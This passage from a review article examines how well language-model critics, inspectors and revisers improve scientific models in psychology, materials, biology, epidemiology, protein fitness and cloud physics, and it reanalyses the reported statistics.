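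There is little evidence that cleaning makes parameters more meaningful. In the learning task, only one of the five runs with both modules had any significant correlation with an outside measure. That run's BIC was 76.06, the same as the standard model's, so the search may have returned the model it started from.

### Two flaws that pass every rule

Two of the best programs that Kwon and colleagues print obey all four rules and still make little sense as psychology.

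The planning program developed from the minimal start stores two numbers for the second stage. One line of code uses them as the values of the two situations a person can reach, and another uses them as the values of the two buttons available there, so each number has two different meanings. The Validator accepts this because it has no rule about what the numbers mean.

The standard memory model has a criterion, which sets how much evidence a person needs before saying "yes, I saw that word". A negative criterion describes someone who says yes readily. The program DisCo developed from this model wrongly rules out negative criteria, because it passes the criterion through a function whose output always lies between 0 and 1. With equal numbers of old and new words, the program can't describe anyone who says yes more than half the time. Models that DisCo developed from the standard one still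 beat it in DisCo's usual scoring, but all five runs scored worse than the standard model when the software fitted all of each person's trials.

### An Inspector for brain tissue, rubber and skin

DisCo's rules are simple enough for a program to test. Other fields have rules that are harder to test, and a language model that reads the code is an obvious candidate for checking them. In *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models*, Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on models of soft materials, which predict the stress in a material from how it is stretched or squeezed. The data came from human brain tissue, pig skin and two kinds of rubber, one real and one simulated.

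These models must satisfy nine physical constraints. For instance, rotating a stretched sample must not change the energy stored in it, and stretching it and letting it return to its original shape must not create energy. A good fit is little evidence that a model satisfies either constraint. The brain data consist of 17 points for each of three ways of loading the tissue, and none of them comes from a rotated copy of the same sample.

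One language model, the Creator, writes a small neural network as code. Another call, the Inspector, reads the code and gives a verdict on each constraint with a short reason. If it finds a violation, the Creator has to revise. Separate programs then test every exported model on many simulated deformations and rotations, and Tacke and colleagues treat the results as the truth. They ran everything with Claude Opus 4.7 and with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model:

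| | Opus | Kimi |
|---|---|---|
| Sound models, Creator alone | 90% | 47% |
| Sound models, with Inspector | 95% | 60% |
| Sound models, Inspector can run the test programs | 93% | 83% |
| Flagged models that really broke a constraint, no test programs | 3% | 63% |

The last row makes it doubtful that the Inspector deserves credit for the improvement from 90% to 95%. When Opus worked alone, 10% of its models broke a constraint, so an Inspector that flagged models at random would be right about 10% of the time. The Opus Inspector was right 3% of the time, or in one case out of roughly 33.

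Rough arithmetic shows that such flags can achieve little. Out of 100 models, ten are faulty. The Inspector flags about 15 at the first attempt (a figure that includes runs with the test programs), and fewer than one of those is faulty. It approves the other 85, of which more than nine are faulty, so 89% of the approved models are sound, no better than the 90% without an Inspector. With about 120 models per condition, the reported gain amounts to six models, and the Creator may simply have produced fewer faulty models in those runs.

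The inspector flagged many sound models and still missed most of the faulty ones. Tacke and colleagues see the false alarms as an error on the safe side, which would be true if the inspector had also caught nearly all the faulty models.

Kimi's flags were a little better than chance, at 63% against a background rate of 53%. It improved greatly when it had access to the test programs. To find out what the language models understood, Tacke and colleagues told them to run these programs only when unsure. Opus therefore used them sparingly and let through faulty models that it had no doubts about. A working system doesn't need this rule and should run every test on every model.

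The test programs can miss violations. They check each model only at sampled deformations, and for the polyconvexity constraint they test a weaker condition that is easier to check numerically. Any violation they find proves the model wrong, so the true share of sound models may be lower than the table shows, but not higher.

### Taking the rules from published papers

In biology, many rules are written only as sentences in papers. Ynetnews' *Newton, Meet AI* describes MEDA, a system from the University of Haifa and the Weizmann Institute that turns such sentences into variables, constraints and differential equations. Its developers tested it on 12 systems, including epidemics, nerve activity and chronic wounds, and five mathematicians with doctorates rated the results. Average biological plausibility was about 0.97 for models from the full version of MEDA and 0.60 for models built from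 data alone.

For the chronic wound, adding more data points of the same kind produced a perfect fit to the curve, but the equations still did not reflect the medical mechanism.

The fall from 0.97 to 0.60 doesn't isolate the effect of constraints, since a system without the papers also loses their descriptions of the mechanism. *Read Before You Fit* (Banerjee, Rahman and Wachs, 2026) comes closer to isolating it. Its program, P2C, extracts formal constraints from a text about a biological system and rejects equations that violate them before any fitting. The paper measures how far the form of the discovered equations is from the true form. With the constraints, the worst error fell from 1.397 to 0.499 on clean data from four systems, and from 13.096 to 1.095 on noisy data. The constraints helped most with noisy data, which many wrong equations fit about equally well.

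Researchers can measure this kind of error only where they already know the equations, so for a new system they can check only how well the curve fits. *SysBio-SR* (2026) collects 198 biological systems from the literature and scores the predicted curves separately from the recovered mechanism. The mechanism score is available for 161 of the 198 systems.

### A tumour with too little room

In *Automating Tumor Dynamics model discovery with Large Language Models*, Soucail, Ferrara and colleagues leave the judgement of plausibility to the language models. One agent writes growth equations following guidelines on plausibility and simplicity. Conventional software fits the equations, and a second agent reads the diagnostics and suggests changes. Each experiment costs about ten cents. Some of the team also worked on APOD, the program that freed an exponent in the Gompertz law.

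On simulated untreated tumours, the system reliably found the classical growth laws. With drug treatment added, it recovered the true model for three of six data sets. On real tumours in mice, it mostly chose logistic growth, or a generalised form of it, because of the BIC and because the data could determine the parameters. But some fitted values were implausible. In one case the fitted starting size was five times larger than the injected cells, and in another the fitted maximum size was 1,900 mm³, where 10,000 is typical. Soucail and colleagues note that expert modellers would have preferred the Gompertz law.

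A made-up tumour shows how the choice of equation can produce such a number. Suppose growth relative to size is half as fast at 1,000 mm³ as at 100 mm³. In the logistic model, relative growth is proportional to 1 − S/K, where S is the size and K its maximum, so

(1 − 1,000/K) / (1 − 100/K) = 1/2, which gives K = 1,900 mm³

In the Gompertz model, it is proportional to ln(K/S):

ln(K/1,000) / ln(K/100) = 1/2, which gives K = 10,000 mm³

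The same slowdown implies a maximum volume one-fifth as large under the logistic equation. If the tumours never grew much beyond 1,000 mm³, both curves might fit, and either could have the better BIC. The implausible maximum would then be the best clue that the equation is wrong.

A program could have acted on that clue. If K has to be near 10,000 mm³, relative growth in the logistic model falls by only 9% between 100 and 1,000 mm³, so the logistic model fits badly and the Gompertz law scores better. A correct limit on one parameter can therefore lead the search to a better equation, even though the limit doesn't specify which equation to use. Here the guidelines mentioned plausibility only in general terms, and neither agent rejected the value.

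*Discovering Ordinary Differential Equations with LLM-Based Qualitative and Quantitative Evaluation* also uses a language model, called the Scientist Agent, to judge equations by both their fit and their content. The system recovered the correct terms more accurately than existing methods on its benchmarks. However, benchmark equations tend to come from textbooks, and language models are probably best at judging plausibility for equations of that kind.

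### Deciding feasibility outside the language model

*Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (Gómez-Guillén, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only to propose values for ten parameters of an anal cancer simulator, whose structure is fixed. Each parameter is the yearly probability that a precancerous lesion disappears by itself in one of ten age groups, from 30–34 to 75–79. According to clinical knowledge, this probability should not rise with age.

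The language model gets this rule in plain words, along with the simulator's errors for each age group, and returns ten numbers and a short explanation. A separate program, the harness, runs the simulation, records the result and, at the end, returns the best set of values that satisfies the rule. The language model can still propose a set that breaks the rule, which wastes a simulation but should not affect the final answer. The check only has to compare each probability with the one before it, and it is exact, unlike a sampled test.

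Without the constraint, the method reached a much lower error than two conventional optimisers. It used 16 simulations, while one optimiser used 110 and the other used hundreds or thousands. With the constraint, its error was comparable to the better optimiser's. Gómez-Guillén and colleagues also value the written explanations, because health authorities want to know how a modeller arrived at the numbers. An explanation can help a reviewer find a step to question, but it is a statement by the language model, not evidence that the values are right.

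### Program, language model or expert

| Check by | Suited to | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Exact rules, applied to every candidate | Whatever the rule or the sampled cases leave out, such as the current trial's reward |
| Language model | Rules that are hard to write as code, such as whether a number keeps one meaning throughout | Violations it is confident about; it may also flag sound models |
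| Human expert | Odd values and mechanisms that nobody wrote a rule for | Most candidates, for lack of time; unfamiliar mechanisms that happen to be true |

Experts are scarce, and no psychologist will read all 1,000 candidates that five DisCo runs produce. It therefore helps to have a program remove the clear violations first, so that an expert reads only the few models that are left. The expert also has to know the field being modeled. MEDA's raters were mathematicians, who can judge whether an equation behaves sensibly but may know little about how wounds heal.

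None of these checks helps when the rule itself is wrong. DisCo's determinism rule stops programs from exploiting luck, but it also excludes a theory in which learning is noisy if the program simulates the noise with random numbers. The ban on negative indexing rejects programs that use position −1 for the latest item in a list of past choices, which is common and harmless. These mistakes do little harm, since the language model can write the same idea in another way. A wrong rule about biology does more harm. P2C, for example, applies its constraints before fitting, so an error in the source text can remove the true equation without testing it against the data.

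Data can correct some rules but not others. A reward cannot influence a button choice made before it, so if a model that breaks this rule scores better, the score is evidence only of a leak. The rule that lesions disappear less often with age is an empirical claim that could be false for some age group. Suppose the true probabilities were 0.20 for one group and 0.25 for the next older group. The rule would force the fit to use about 0.22 for both, and the simulator would predict too little cancer in the younger group and too much in the older one. A harness that saves each rejected candidate with the rule it broke lets a researcher notice this, relax the rule and test both versions on data from another population.

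## How the reviser responds to right and wrong critiques

The quality of a critique and the reviser's response to it are separate matters, and either can make a fitted model worse. The dugong models illustrate the four cases:

| Critique | Reviser follows it | Reviser does not |
|---|---|---|
| Right: growth slows with age | The new curve levels off, provided the code is correct | The straight line stays, and so does the misfit |
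| Wrong: growth pauses at age twelve | The model gains a mechanism that dugongs do not have | The model stays as it was |

A reviser that carries out every critique makes good changes only when the critic is right, so judging a reviser requires measuring both how often it carries out right critiques and how often it carries out wrong ones. If 70 of 100 critiques are right, a reviser that follows all 100 makes 70 good changes and 30 bad ones. A reviser that follows 80% of the right critiques and 20% of the wrong ones makes 56 good changes and six bad ones. The fitting loop's final score is not enough to work out either rate, because it also depends on how often the critic is right.

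### Revising with exact feedback

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models revise when the critiques are certain to be right. Nineteen models wrote short texts under rules that a program can test. After each draft, the program listed every rule the text still broke, and the model could revise up to eight times. The same rules decided success, so no failure could come from a wrong or incomplete critique.

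There were 480 tasks of each of three kinds:

- **Exact length.** The text must have a given number of words, between 10 and 500, and contain three to five given words or phrases. The feedback states how many words to add or delete and which phrases are missing.
- **Word placement.** Given words must appear, in some tasks at particular positions or at the ends of sentences.
- **Sentence rules.** The text must have a given number of sentences, and it must either avoid certain words or keep each sentence within a length limit.

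After eight revisions, the average success rate was 42% for exact length, 47% for word placement and 77% for sentence rules. The averages hide very large differences between language models, as these results for exact length show:

| Language model | First draft | After 1 revision | After 2 | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 32.4% | 63.0% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 42.4% | 71.8% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
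| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 12.5% | 25.8% | 56.5% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 8.4% | 13.4% | 26.3% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3% | 5.2% | 9.4% | 14.0% | 15.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 almost always succeeded on all three kinds of task, but needed several attempts. On its first revision, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired only 29% of its faulty drafts, even though the feedback gave the exact number of words to add or delete. BoxLM's search for dugong models ran for only three rounds, which would leave a reviser few chances to recover from a failed edit.

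Worse first drafts do not explain the weaker results. In 240 of the length tasks, Jiang and colleagues had different language models revise the same draft. When revising drafts by GLM-4 9B, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 85.4% of the time, compared with 8.3% for GLM-4 9B. Llama did better with the other models' drafts than with its own.

A reviser can fail by making an edit of the wrong size. In a separate test of single revisions, Qwen3 32B could delete too many words when told to cut and add too few when told to add. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when asked for anything from deleting ten words to adding twenty.

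Repetition was even more common. Depending on the task type, 79% to 90% of failed attempts contained an exact copy of an earlier draft, and 49% to 71% ended with three identical drafts in a row. In the length tasks, language models that often repeated themselves by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed in the next four, even after adjusting for how far the text still was from its target.

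When Llama 3.1 8B or GLM-4 9B began to repeat itself on length tasks, Jiang and colleagues deleted everything from the prompt except the task, the current draft and the checker's latest report. The share of next drafts that were new rose by 42 percentage points for Llama and 49 for GLM, but final success rose by only 11 points for Llama, to 22%, and 5 points for GLM, to 8%. In some of the other tasks, clearing the prompt made repetition more likely.

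Extra rounds of revision also helped little. Jiang and colleagues continued 144 failed attempts for up to 32 revisions, and 12 succeeded, ten of them Llama's. Llama revised other models' drafts well, so passing a program that keeps failing to a different model may work better than giving the same model more rounds, but Jiang and colleagues tested such exchanges only on first drafts.

These percentages don't apply to scientific models. Language models are bad at counting words, and a reviser that writes code can often run a program to do its arithmetic, but a critique of a scientific model rarely specifies how large the edit should be. In either setting, a program can easily catch repetition by comparing each new version with all the earlier ones. Without that check before fitting, the software may refit an old model, and random error in its score may look like a small improvement.

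### Right critique, wrong code

A reviser can also accept a right critique and choose the right remedy, but write faulty code. Li and colleagues report such a case with CriticAL, their critic that uses statistical tests to check for suspected flaws in a model. The reviser correctly switched to a categorical likelihood, which gives each possible outcome its own probability. This likelihood needs a table of scores, called logits, with one row per observation and one column per outcome. The reviser did not transpose the table correctly, so its rows and columns did not match the data.

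Swapping rows and columns often stops a program with an error. But if the numbers of observations and outcomes are equal, the program runs and assigns the score for observation 2 and outcome 3 to observation 3 and outcome 2. The model then fits badly, and a reader of the log may blame the categorical likelihood rather than the swap.

Guan, Datta and colleagues (*NIMMGen*, 2026) counted how often such programs crash. They used GPT-4.1 to write epidemic models for COVID-19 in two Colombian cities, influenza in the United States, and MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant bacterium, in Virginia. In each model, a neural network estimates quantities such as the infection rate for each place and week, and ordinary epidemic equations use those estimates to predict case numbers. In some conditions, GPT-4.1 had to write the neural network as well as the equations.

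With a single prompt and no feedback, 4 to 12 of 20 programs crashed, depending on the data and the condition. HDTwinGen, an earlier loop with feedback, averaged 2 to 9 crashes in its last 20 attempts. Guan and colleagues' loop, NIMMGen, averaged 1 to 5. Their examples include a wrongly indented line and a function call with the wrong types of argument.

NIMMGen keeps earlier error messages in the prompt, along with suggested fixes. An ablation on the influenza data shows what this contributes:

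| Average number of crashes | First 20 attempts | Last 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| With error messages | 3.51 | 2.67 |
| Without | 4.73 | 3.92 |

The error messages prevented about 1.2 crashes per 20 attempts in both halves of the run. Guan and colleagues take the result as a sign that the system learns to debug as it goes. However, crashes fell by about 0.8 over the run with or without the messages, so something else must explain the decline. The language model may be copying from the best working programs so far, which are also in the prompt.

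A crash at least tells the loop that something is wrong. Guan and colleagues also print programs that run but make no sense as epidemic models. One of them divides the population into susceptible (S), exposed (E), infectious (I), removed (R) and dead (M) people. Two of its equations are:

change in E = new infections − κE + imported cases

change in R = γI + αE + κ(1 − s)E

Here κ is the rate at which people leave the exposed group, s is the share of them who become infectious, γ is the recovery rate, and α is an additional rate at which exposed people move to the removed group, R. Guan and colleagues object that exposed people can reach R by two unrelated routes, which makes the rates impossible to identify.

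The code also has a simpler error, which the paper does not mention. It adds αE people to R without subtracting them from E. With 1,000 exposed people and α at 0.1, this adds 100 people to the total population at every step. The same program also removes some infectious people from I without adding them to any other group. A critic could read the resulting misfit as evidence for a new route of infection, when the actual fix is to subtract αE from E.

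Another printed program uses a rate as if it were a number of people. At a weekly rate of 0.1, a tenth of a group should move each week, but this code moves a tenth of a person.

To catch faults like these, NIMMGen uses another call to the language model to translate the code into equations and judge whether they make sense. On the influenza data, when the language model wrote only the epidemic equations, forecast error was lower with this check than without it (4.81 against 8.46). When it also wrote the neural network, the error was slightly higher with the check (21.82 against 19.25), but the difference was well within the spread between runs. Forecast error is a poor measure of this check because a senseless model can forecast well. A better test would count how many faulty models and how many sound models the check rejects.

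### Correct answers that change under criticism

Evidence on wrong critiques comes mainly from question answering, not model fitting. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and earth science. After its first answer, the model received a templated message that challenged the answer, asked the model to check it or agreed with it, and then the model answered again. The messages contained nothing specific to the question, so a challenge to a correct answer was a wrong critique with no supporting argument.

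On the biology questions, the accuracy of Qwen3-max, a large model from Alibaba, fell from 51.16% to 48.84%. Answers to 6.98% of all questions went from right to wrong, and answers to another 4.65% went from wrong to right. The paper's introduction gives the 6.98% as a share of the initially correct answers, but the results table defines it as a share of all questions. The accuracy figures add up only under the table's definition, since 51.16 + 4.65 − 6.98 is 48.83, which matches the final accuracy apart from rounding. As a share of the initially correct answers, the loss is 13.6%, or about one in seven.

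The percentages are consistent with a test of 172 questions in which 88 answers were correct at first, 12 of those became wrong after criticism, and eight wrong answers became correct. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time, so the fall in accuracy is weak evidence that criticism does more harm than good. In chemistry and earth science, Qwen3-max gained slightly more correct answers than it lost.

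The net loss of four correct answers came from 20 changes, most of which accuracy alone would not have shown. Some of those 20 answers might have changed without any criticism, so the comparison would need a condition in which the language model answers twice without being criticized.

ReCrit is also the name of a training method that rewards a language model according to how its answer changes. Correcting a wrong answer earns 1 point and keeping a right one earns 0.6, while staying wrong costs 0.1 and abandoning a right answer costs 1. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the averages over the three subjects were:

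| Version | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.78% | 2.68% | 45.4% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.89% | 3.72% | 45.0% |
| ReCrit without its last step | 8.11% | 1.68% | 53.0% |
| Complete ReCrit | 13.54% | 4.58% | 55.6% |

Rewarding only the final answer made the language model change its answers more often, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. ReCrit's last step is an extra call that rereads the question and the candidate answers and selects one. This step raises accuracy, but the complete system also replaces right answers with wrong ones more often than the untrained model does. The version without the last step may be the better choice when keeping right answers is especially important.

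A reviser of scientific models usually works in a loop that can fit the changed model and compare scores, a check that these language models lacked. But a wrong critique of a scientific model also comes with a specific and plausible argument, which may make it harder to resist than a challenge without one. Xu and colleagues' results don't show which difference matters more.

### A reviser that may refuse

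AutoCog, the automated cognitive scientist of Jagadish and colleagues, explicitly allows its reviser to reject feedback. The system studies how people choose between two products after seeing ratings from several experts, some more reliable than others. An arbiter (a language model call) compares two competing theories with people's choices and recommends how to revise or replace the weaker one. The reviser then writes up to ten candidates, one at a time, and another critic comments on each.

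The reviser's prompt lets it ignore the arbiter's feedback if it considers the feedback inaccurate or unhelpful. It must then explain why, and how its own proposal deals with the failures the arbiter found, so researchers have a written explanation that they can check.

The prompt for the critic that comments on the candidates conflicts with this permission. It requires the critic to stay within the type of mechanism the arbiter recommended, and to ask for a return to that type if a candidate departs from it. A reviser that correctly rejects the arbiter's advice will therefore be asked to follow it after all. However, a program decides which candidates survive. It compares simulated with observed behaviour over all the experiments so far, and accepts a candidate only if its average error is lower than that of the best one yet.

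The same program labels each earlier critique according to whether the next candidate was an improvement. The reviser is instructed to give less weight to advice that led to a rejected candidate, and the critic is instructed not to repeat it. This should filter out wrong critiques, but a correct critique gets the same label if the reviser implements it incorrectly. In the neuron example, a correct diagnosis would have been marked down because the line of code meant to set a minimum time constant had no effect.

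Jagadish and colleagues do not report a test of how the permission to refuse affects the reviser. Their control experiments varied how the system designs experiments and which measure it uses to compare theories, but left this permission in place. A direct test could use simulated participants whose strategy the experimenter knows. The reviser would receive both correct and deliberately wrong recommendations, with and without the permission, and the experimenter would count how many of each kind it followed.

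### Checking the code change

Checks on the code show only whether the reviser implemented a critique correctly, so code that faithfully follows a wrong critique passes them all.

The simplest check is to compare the old and new code line by line and match each change to something the critique asked for. Any change without a match needs a separate reason. The comparison also draws attention to missing lines. For example, a reader who sees αE added to the removed group will look for the line that subtracts it from the exposed group.

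The effect of a change is much easier to judge if the reviser makes only one per round. In a NIMMGen run on the influenza data, the validation error fell from about 17.2 to 5.9 between iterations 31 and 32. Guan and colleagues credit the improvement to new limits on the parameters, a nonlinear infection term, adjustable smoothing and a switch to reported new cases as the output. Because the reviser made these changes together, we can't tell from the score which of them mattered. The same is true of the neuron model, where the reviser made two changes at once.

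Regression tests, in the programmer's sense, are small cases with known answers that a program reruns after every edit. A few of them would catch most of the coding faults described so far:

| Test | Fault it reveals |
|---|---|
| Set the new term's coefficient to zero; the predictions must equal the old model's | An accidental change elsewhere in the code |
| Switch off imported cases and add up all groups, including the dead; the total must stay constant | People who appear or vanish |
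| Give one observation an overwhelming score for one outcome; the model must predict that outcome for it | Swapped rows and columns |
| Run the old and new code with the same parameter values and random seed, in a case the change should affect; the outputs must differ | A change that does nothing |

It also helps to repeat the measurement behind the critique. If the critique was that a radon model misses the difference in radon levels between basements and first floors, the researcher can compute that difference in data simulated from the revised model. If the score has improved but the difference is still missing, the revision has fixed a different problem from the one in the critique.

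The description of a change needs checking as well. Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge that AutoCog tests whether a theory's code runs and predicts the data, but not whether the code matches the theory's verbal description. In one of its winning theories, people add up the experts' ratings, weighting each by the expert's reliability^γ, where γ ranges from 0 to 10. According to the description, a large γ reproduces a strategy called take-the-best, in which the most reliable expert who favours one product decides alone.

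The code can reproduce take-the-best for experts with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. At γ = 10, their weights are 0.35, 0.11, 0.03 and 0.01, so the best expert outweighs the other three combined. But for reliabilities of 0.75, 0.72 and 0.70, the weights are 0.056, 0.037 and 0.028, so the two weaker experts together can overrule the best one. The code can't reproduce take-the-best when the experts are about equally reliable, although the description implies that it can.

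## Whether repeated critique improves the fitted model

A critic can be right, and the reviser can follow it correctly, and the critique may still be worth nothing, because the reviser would have reached an equally good model without it. The value of critique is therefore a difference between two results:

value of critique = result with critique − result of the same budget spent without it

The budget includes every call to a language model, every fit and, in a laboratory, every new measurement. The result should be a score on held-out data. What "without it" means depends on what the experimenter wants to know:

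| Without critique, the budget goes to | A better result with critique shows that |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the first model stays | Revising helps, for whatever reason |
| Random changes to the model | The choice of changes helps |
| Independent attempts, keeping the best | Building on earlier attempts helps |
| One critique at the start | Repeating the critique helps |
| Revisions that see only a score | The words of the critique help |

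Many papers report only the first comparison, which is the easiest to win.

### Why a rising score is weak evidence

Papers often plot the best score so far against the number of rounds. That curve can't fall, and it would rise even if the language model learned nothing. Suppose a language model writes growth models for the 27 dugongs without any feedback, and their ELPDs scatter around 20 with a standard deviation of 2. On average, the best of the first eight programs scores 22.8, the best of 16 23.5, and the best of 24 23.9. BoxLM's search also ran three rounds of eight programs, so on a plot of its results, this curve would look like steady improvement from critique.

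Scoring the winner on held-out data corrects only for luck in the score used to select it. If some of the 24 programs are better than others, selecting from that many attempts produces a better model even if the critique doesn't help. Measuring the critique's contribution requires a second search with the same number of attempts and no critique.

Loops that collect data have a further reason to improve. The fit gets better as measurements accumulate, whatever the critic writes.

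### Thirty-six proteins, 96 measurements at a time

Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, ran most of these comparisons side by side. They studied protein fitness, meaning how well a protein works after a change to one of its amino acids. The fitted model is a statistical predictor, by default a form of linear regression, and does not represent a biological mechanism. It still goes through the usual loop of fitting, diagnosis, revision and refitting.

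The study simulated rounds of measurement using 36 existing data sets, called assays, which cover 101,201 altered proteins in total. Each run began with 96 measurements, the number that fits on one laboratory plate, and added 96 more in each of six rounds, for a total of 672. A quarter of the altered proteins were held out for testing.

In every round, Claude Opus 5 read a diagnostic report containing the predictor's cross-validated score, its errors by protein region and amino acid type, and a check on whether its uncertainty estimates were reliable. Opus could then change any of 15 settings. Most controlled the predictor, such as its inputs and how it was fitted. The rest made up the acquisition rule, which picked the next 96 proteins to measure.

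A program kept a change to the predictor only if the cross-validated score improved. Changes to the acquisition rule always took effect, because the measurements already collected can't show how useful the next ones will be.

The main outcome is the rank correlation ρ between predicted and measured fitness, transformed to z = artanh(ρ) and averaged over the last four rounds. A z of 0.60 corresponds to a correlation of 0.54. The second outcome is the number of the test set's best proteins that appear among the 96 highest predictions, divided by the largest number that could appear there.

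| Changes to the predictor | Choice of measurements | Ranking (z) | Best proteins found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 0.603 | 0.349 |
| Random edits | Random edits to the rule | 0.597 | 0.359 |
| Automatic search | Automatic search | 0.623 | 0.354 |
| Opus, every round | Opus, every round | 0.590 | 0.391 |
| Opus, every round, shown only the score | Opus, every round | 0.590 | 0.403 |
| Opus, once | Opus, once | 0.600 | 0.390 |
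| Opus, every round | Random | 0.647 | 0.358 |
| None | Fixed adaptive rule | 0.589 | 0.383 |
| Opus, every round | Fixed adaptive rule | 0.576 | 0.406 |

The fixed adaptive rule prefers proteins with a high prediction or a high uncertainty.

Zeng and Luo chose in advance to test their question with one comparison, between full control by Opus and random edits, on ranking. They detected no advantage for Opus. The difference was −0.008 (95% interval −0.034 to 0.018), and Opus did better on 20 of the 36 assays.

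This does not show that Opus and random edits are equally good. Before the test, the researchers had set 0.02 as the largest difference they would treat as negligible, and the data did not establish that the true difference is that small (p = 0.17). The interval rules out an advantage of 0.02 for Opus on this outcome but allows a disadvantage of up to 0.034.

All other results are exploratory and come from 84 comparisons for each outcome. The clearest are credible after correction for multiple comparisons, but they need to be replicated.

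Five more rounds of advice from Opus did not detectably improve on a single recommendation in the first round. Compared with the single-recommendation version, full control changed ranking by −0.011 (−0.028 to 0.007) and the share of best proteins found by 0.0005 (−0.012 to 0.013). These intervals don't prove that the two versions perform equally well. Replacing the diagnostic report with a bare score changed the average ranking by 0.0006.

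The nine first-round explanations from Opus that Zeng and Luo reproduce suggest a reason. In all nine, Opus recommends stronger regularisation, meaning a larger penalty on big coefficients, even though it saw only the score in three of those runs. A statistician could give the same advice without looking at any diagnostics, because there are only 96 measurements and a long list of inputs. The advice is good, but it only needs to be applied once to each predictor.

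### Better advice with less control

Opus did best on ranking when it could change only the predictor and the measurements were chosen at random. In that setting, its edits raised z by 0.043 (0.027 to 0.059) compared with no edits, with gains on 31 of 36 assays. This corresponds to a rise in rank correlation from about 0.54 to 0.57. z was also 0.024 higher (0.007 to 0.040) with these edits than with the automatic search, which nominally had five times as much computing time as the calls to Opus.

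This is good evidence that a language model can propose useful changes. It is weaker evidence that repetition helps, because the experiment has no version in which Opus advises once and the measurements are chosen at random. The whole gain of 0.043 might come from the first round.

Control over the measurements cancels the benefit partly because there is a trade-off between the two outcomes. Measuring mostly promising proteins gives the predictor more data about the top of the range and less about the rest. With Opus editing the predictor, switching from random measurements to the fixed adaptive rule raised the share of best proteins found by 0.047 but lowered z by 0.071.

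The trade-off also explains most of full control's advantage in finding the best proteins. Full control scored 0.032 higher than random edits on this outcome (0.014 to 0.049). Its score was 0.391, while fixed adaptive rules with no language model scored 0.380 to 0.384 and random measurements without edits scored 0.349. Most of the gain therefore comes from measuring promising proteins, which a one-line rule can do.

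The feedback itself may also be part of the explanation. When Opus chose the measurements, the cross-validated z was 0.152 lower than the z on the test set, compared with a gap of 0.032 for random measurements without edits. The proteins Opus chose to measure had become unlike those in the test set, yet results on them determined which edits were kept. Zeng and Luo call this a lead to follow up, since they did not vary the gap on its own.

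In a harder version of the test, whole positions in the protein were missing from the training data. Full control reached 0.461 and random edits reached 0.439, but the difference is still inconclusive (−0.003 to 0.048). The automatic search reached 0.506, so on these results it is a better starting point than a language model for predicting at new positions.

### Ten language models write equations for rain

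Rain in warm clouds begins when droplets collide and merge. Climate models can't simulate individual droplets, so they use a few equations to estimate how fast cloud water turns into rain. In *Can LLM Agents Improve Imperfect Earth System Model Parameterizations?*, Lamb (2026) asked ten language models to write such equations as code. The data came from 819 detailed simulations of colliding droplets, 100 of which were used only for the final test.

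Each language model wrote ten schemes in a single attempt and ten more over four rounds. Between rounds, a program ran the scheme on training simulations and returned the results. The feedback was automatic, so the experiment measures the value of repeated feedback in general rather than of a written critique.

For eight of the ten language models, the median error in rain mass was lower after four rounds than after single attempts, but the improvement was statistically significant for only one. If feedback had no effect, the median error would fall for eight or more of the ten models about 5% of the time, so the pattern hints at a real but small benefit. The one significant result adds little evidence, because ten tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one significant result by chance 40% of the time.

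Lamb also compared repeated feedback with independent attempts, which many papers don't do. For half of the language models, the best of four independent attempts did at least as well as the median scheme from four rounds of feedback. Both approaches use four calls, but at the prices in the paper, four independent attempts cost about 70% more on average than one scheme refined over four rounds, because a later round needs less new text and reasoning than a fresh start. The comparison also favors the independent attempts by setting their best result against the median refined scheme, whereas a laboratory that can afford several refined schemes would keep the best of those too.

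Both language models that Lamb tried, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, did better with twelve rounds than with four. Gemini gained more, mainly because its shorter searches often failed to produce a working scheme. The best scheme from each model beat the most accurate published one, by Seifert and Beheng, and Claude's best also beat a retuned version of it. Lamb did not run a matching set of twelve independent attempts, so part of the gain from longer searches may again come from having more chances.

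Retuning turned out to be the hardest competitor. It leaves the equations alone and refits eight of their constants to the training simulations. Of the 100 schemes refined over four rounds, 19 had a lower error than the published Seifert and Beheng scheme, seven of them from Opus 5.5. Only two beat the retuned version, and Opus 5.5 wrote both. The better of the two compares as follows:

| Error on the 100 test simulations | Published | Retuned | Best scheme from Opus 5.5 |
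|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error in rain mass | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Timing of the first rain | 7.7 min | 6.0 min | 5.5 min |
| Percentage error in rain mass | 191% | 47% | 48% |

Refitting the constants lowered the first error by 0.08, and the new equations lowered it by another 0.02. On the percentage measure, which gives more weight to moments with little rain, the new scheme has no advantage. It was also picked from 100 candidates for its low test error, so its lead may shrink on new simulations. The scheme keeps Seifert and Beheng's formula for how the first raindrops form, which is based on cloud mass and droplet size, and changes the corrections around it.

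A loop that starts from a published model should therefore refit that model first. Without the refitted model for comparison, a reader would have credited the language models with 19 improvements instead of two.

### Words, numbers or both

ModelSMC's neuron task offers a direct test of what the words of a critique add. Wahl and colleagues ran the search with a written critique, with numerical measures, and with both. As before, a lower score is better:

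| Feedback to the reviser | Median score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Written critique (ten runs) | 256.00 | 255.05 to 262.03 |
| Written critique and measures (five runs) | 254.82 | 233.71 to 262.89 |
| Measures only (five runs) | 258.30 | 245.49 to 262.89 |

The three intervals overlap almost completely. With five runs in two of the conditions, the experiment could have missed a difference of several points, so it is safest to say that we don't yet know whether the words matter here.

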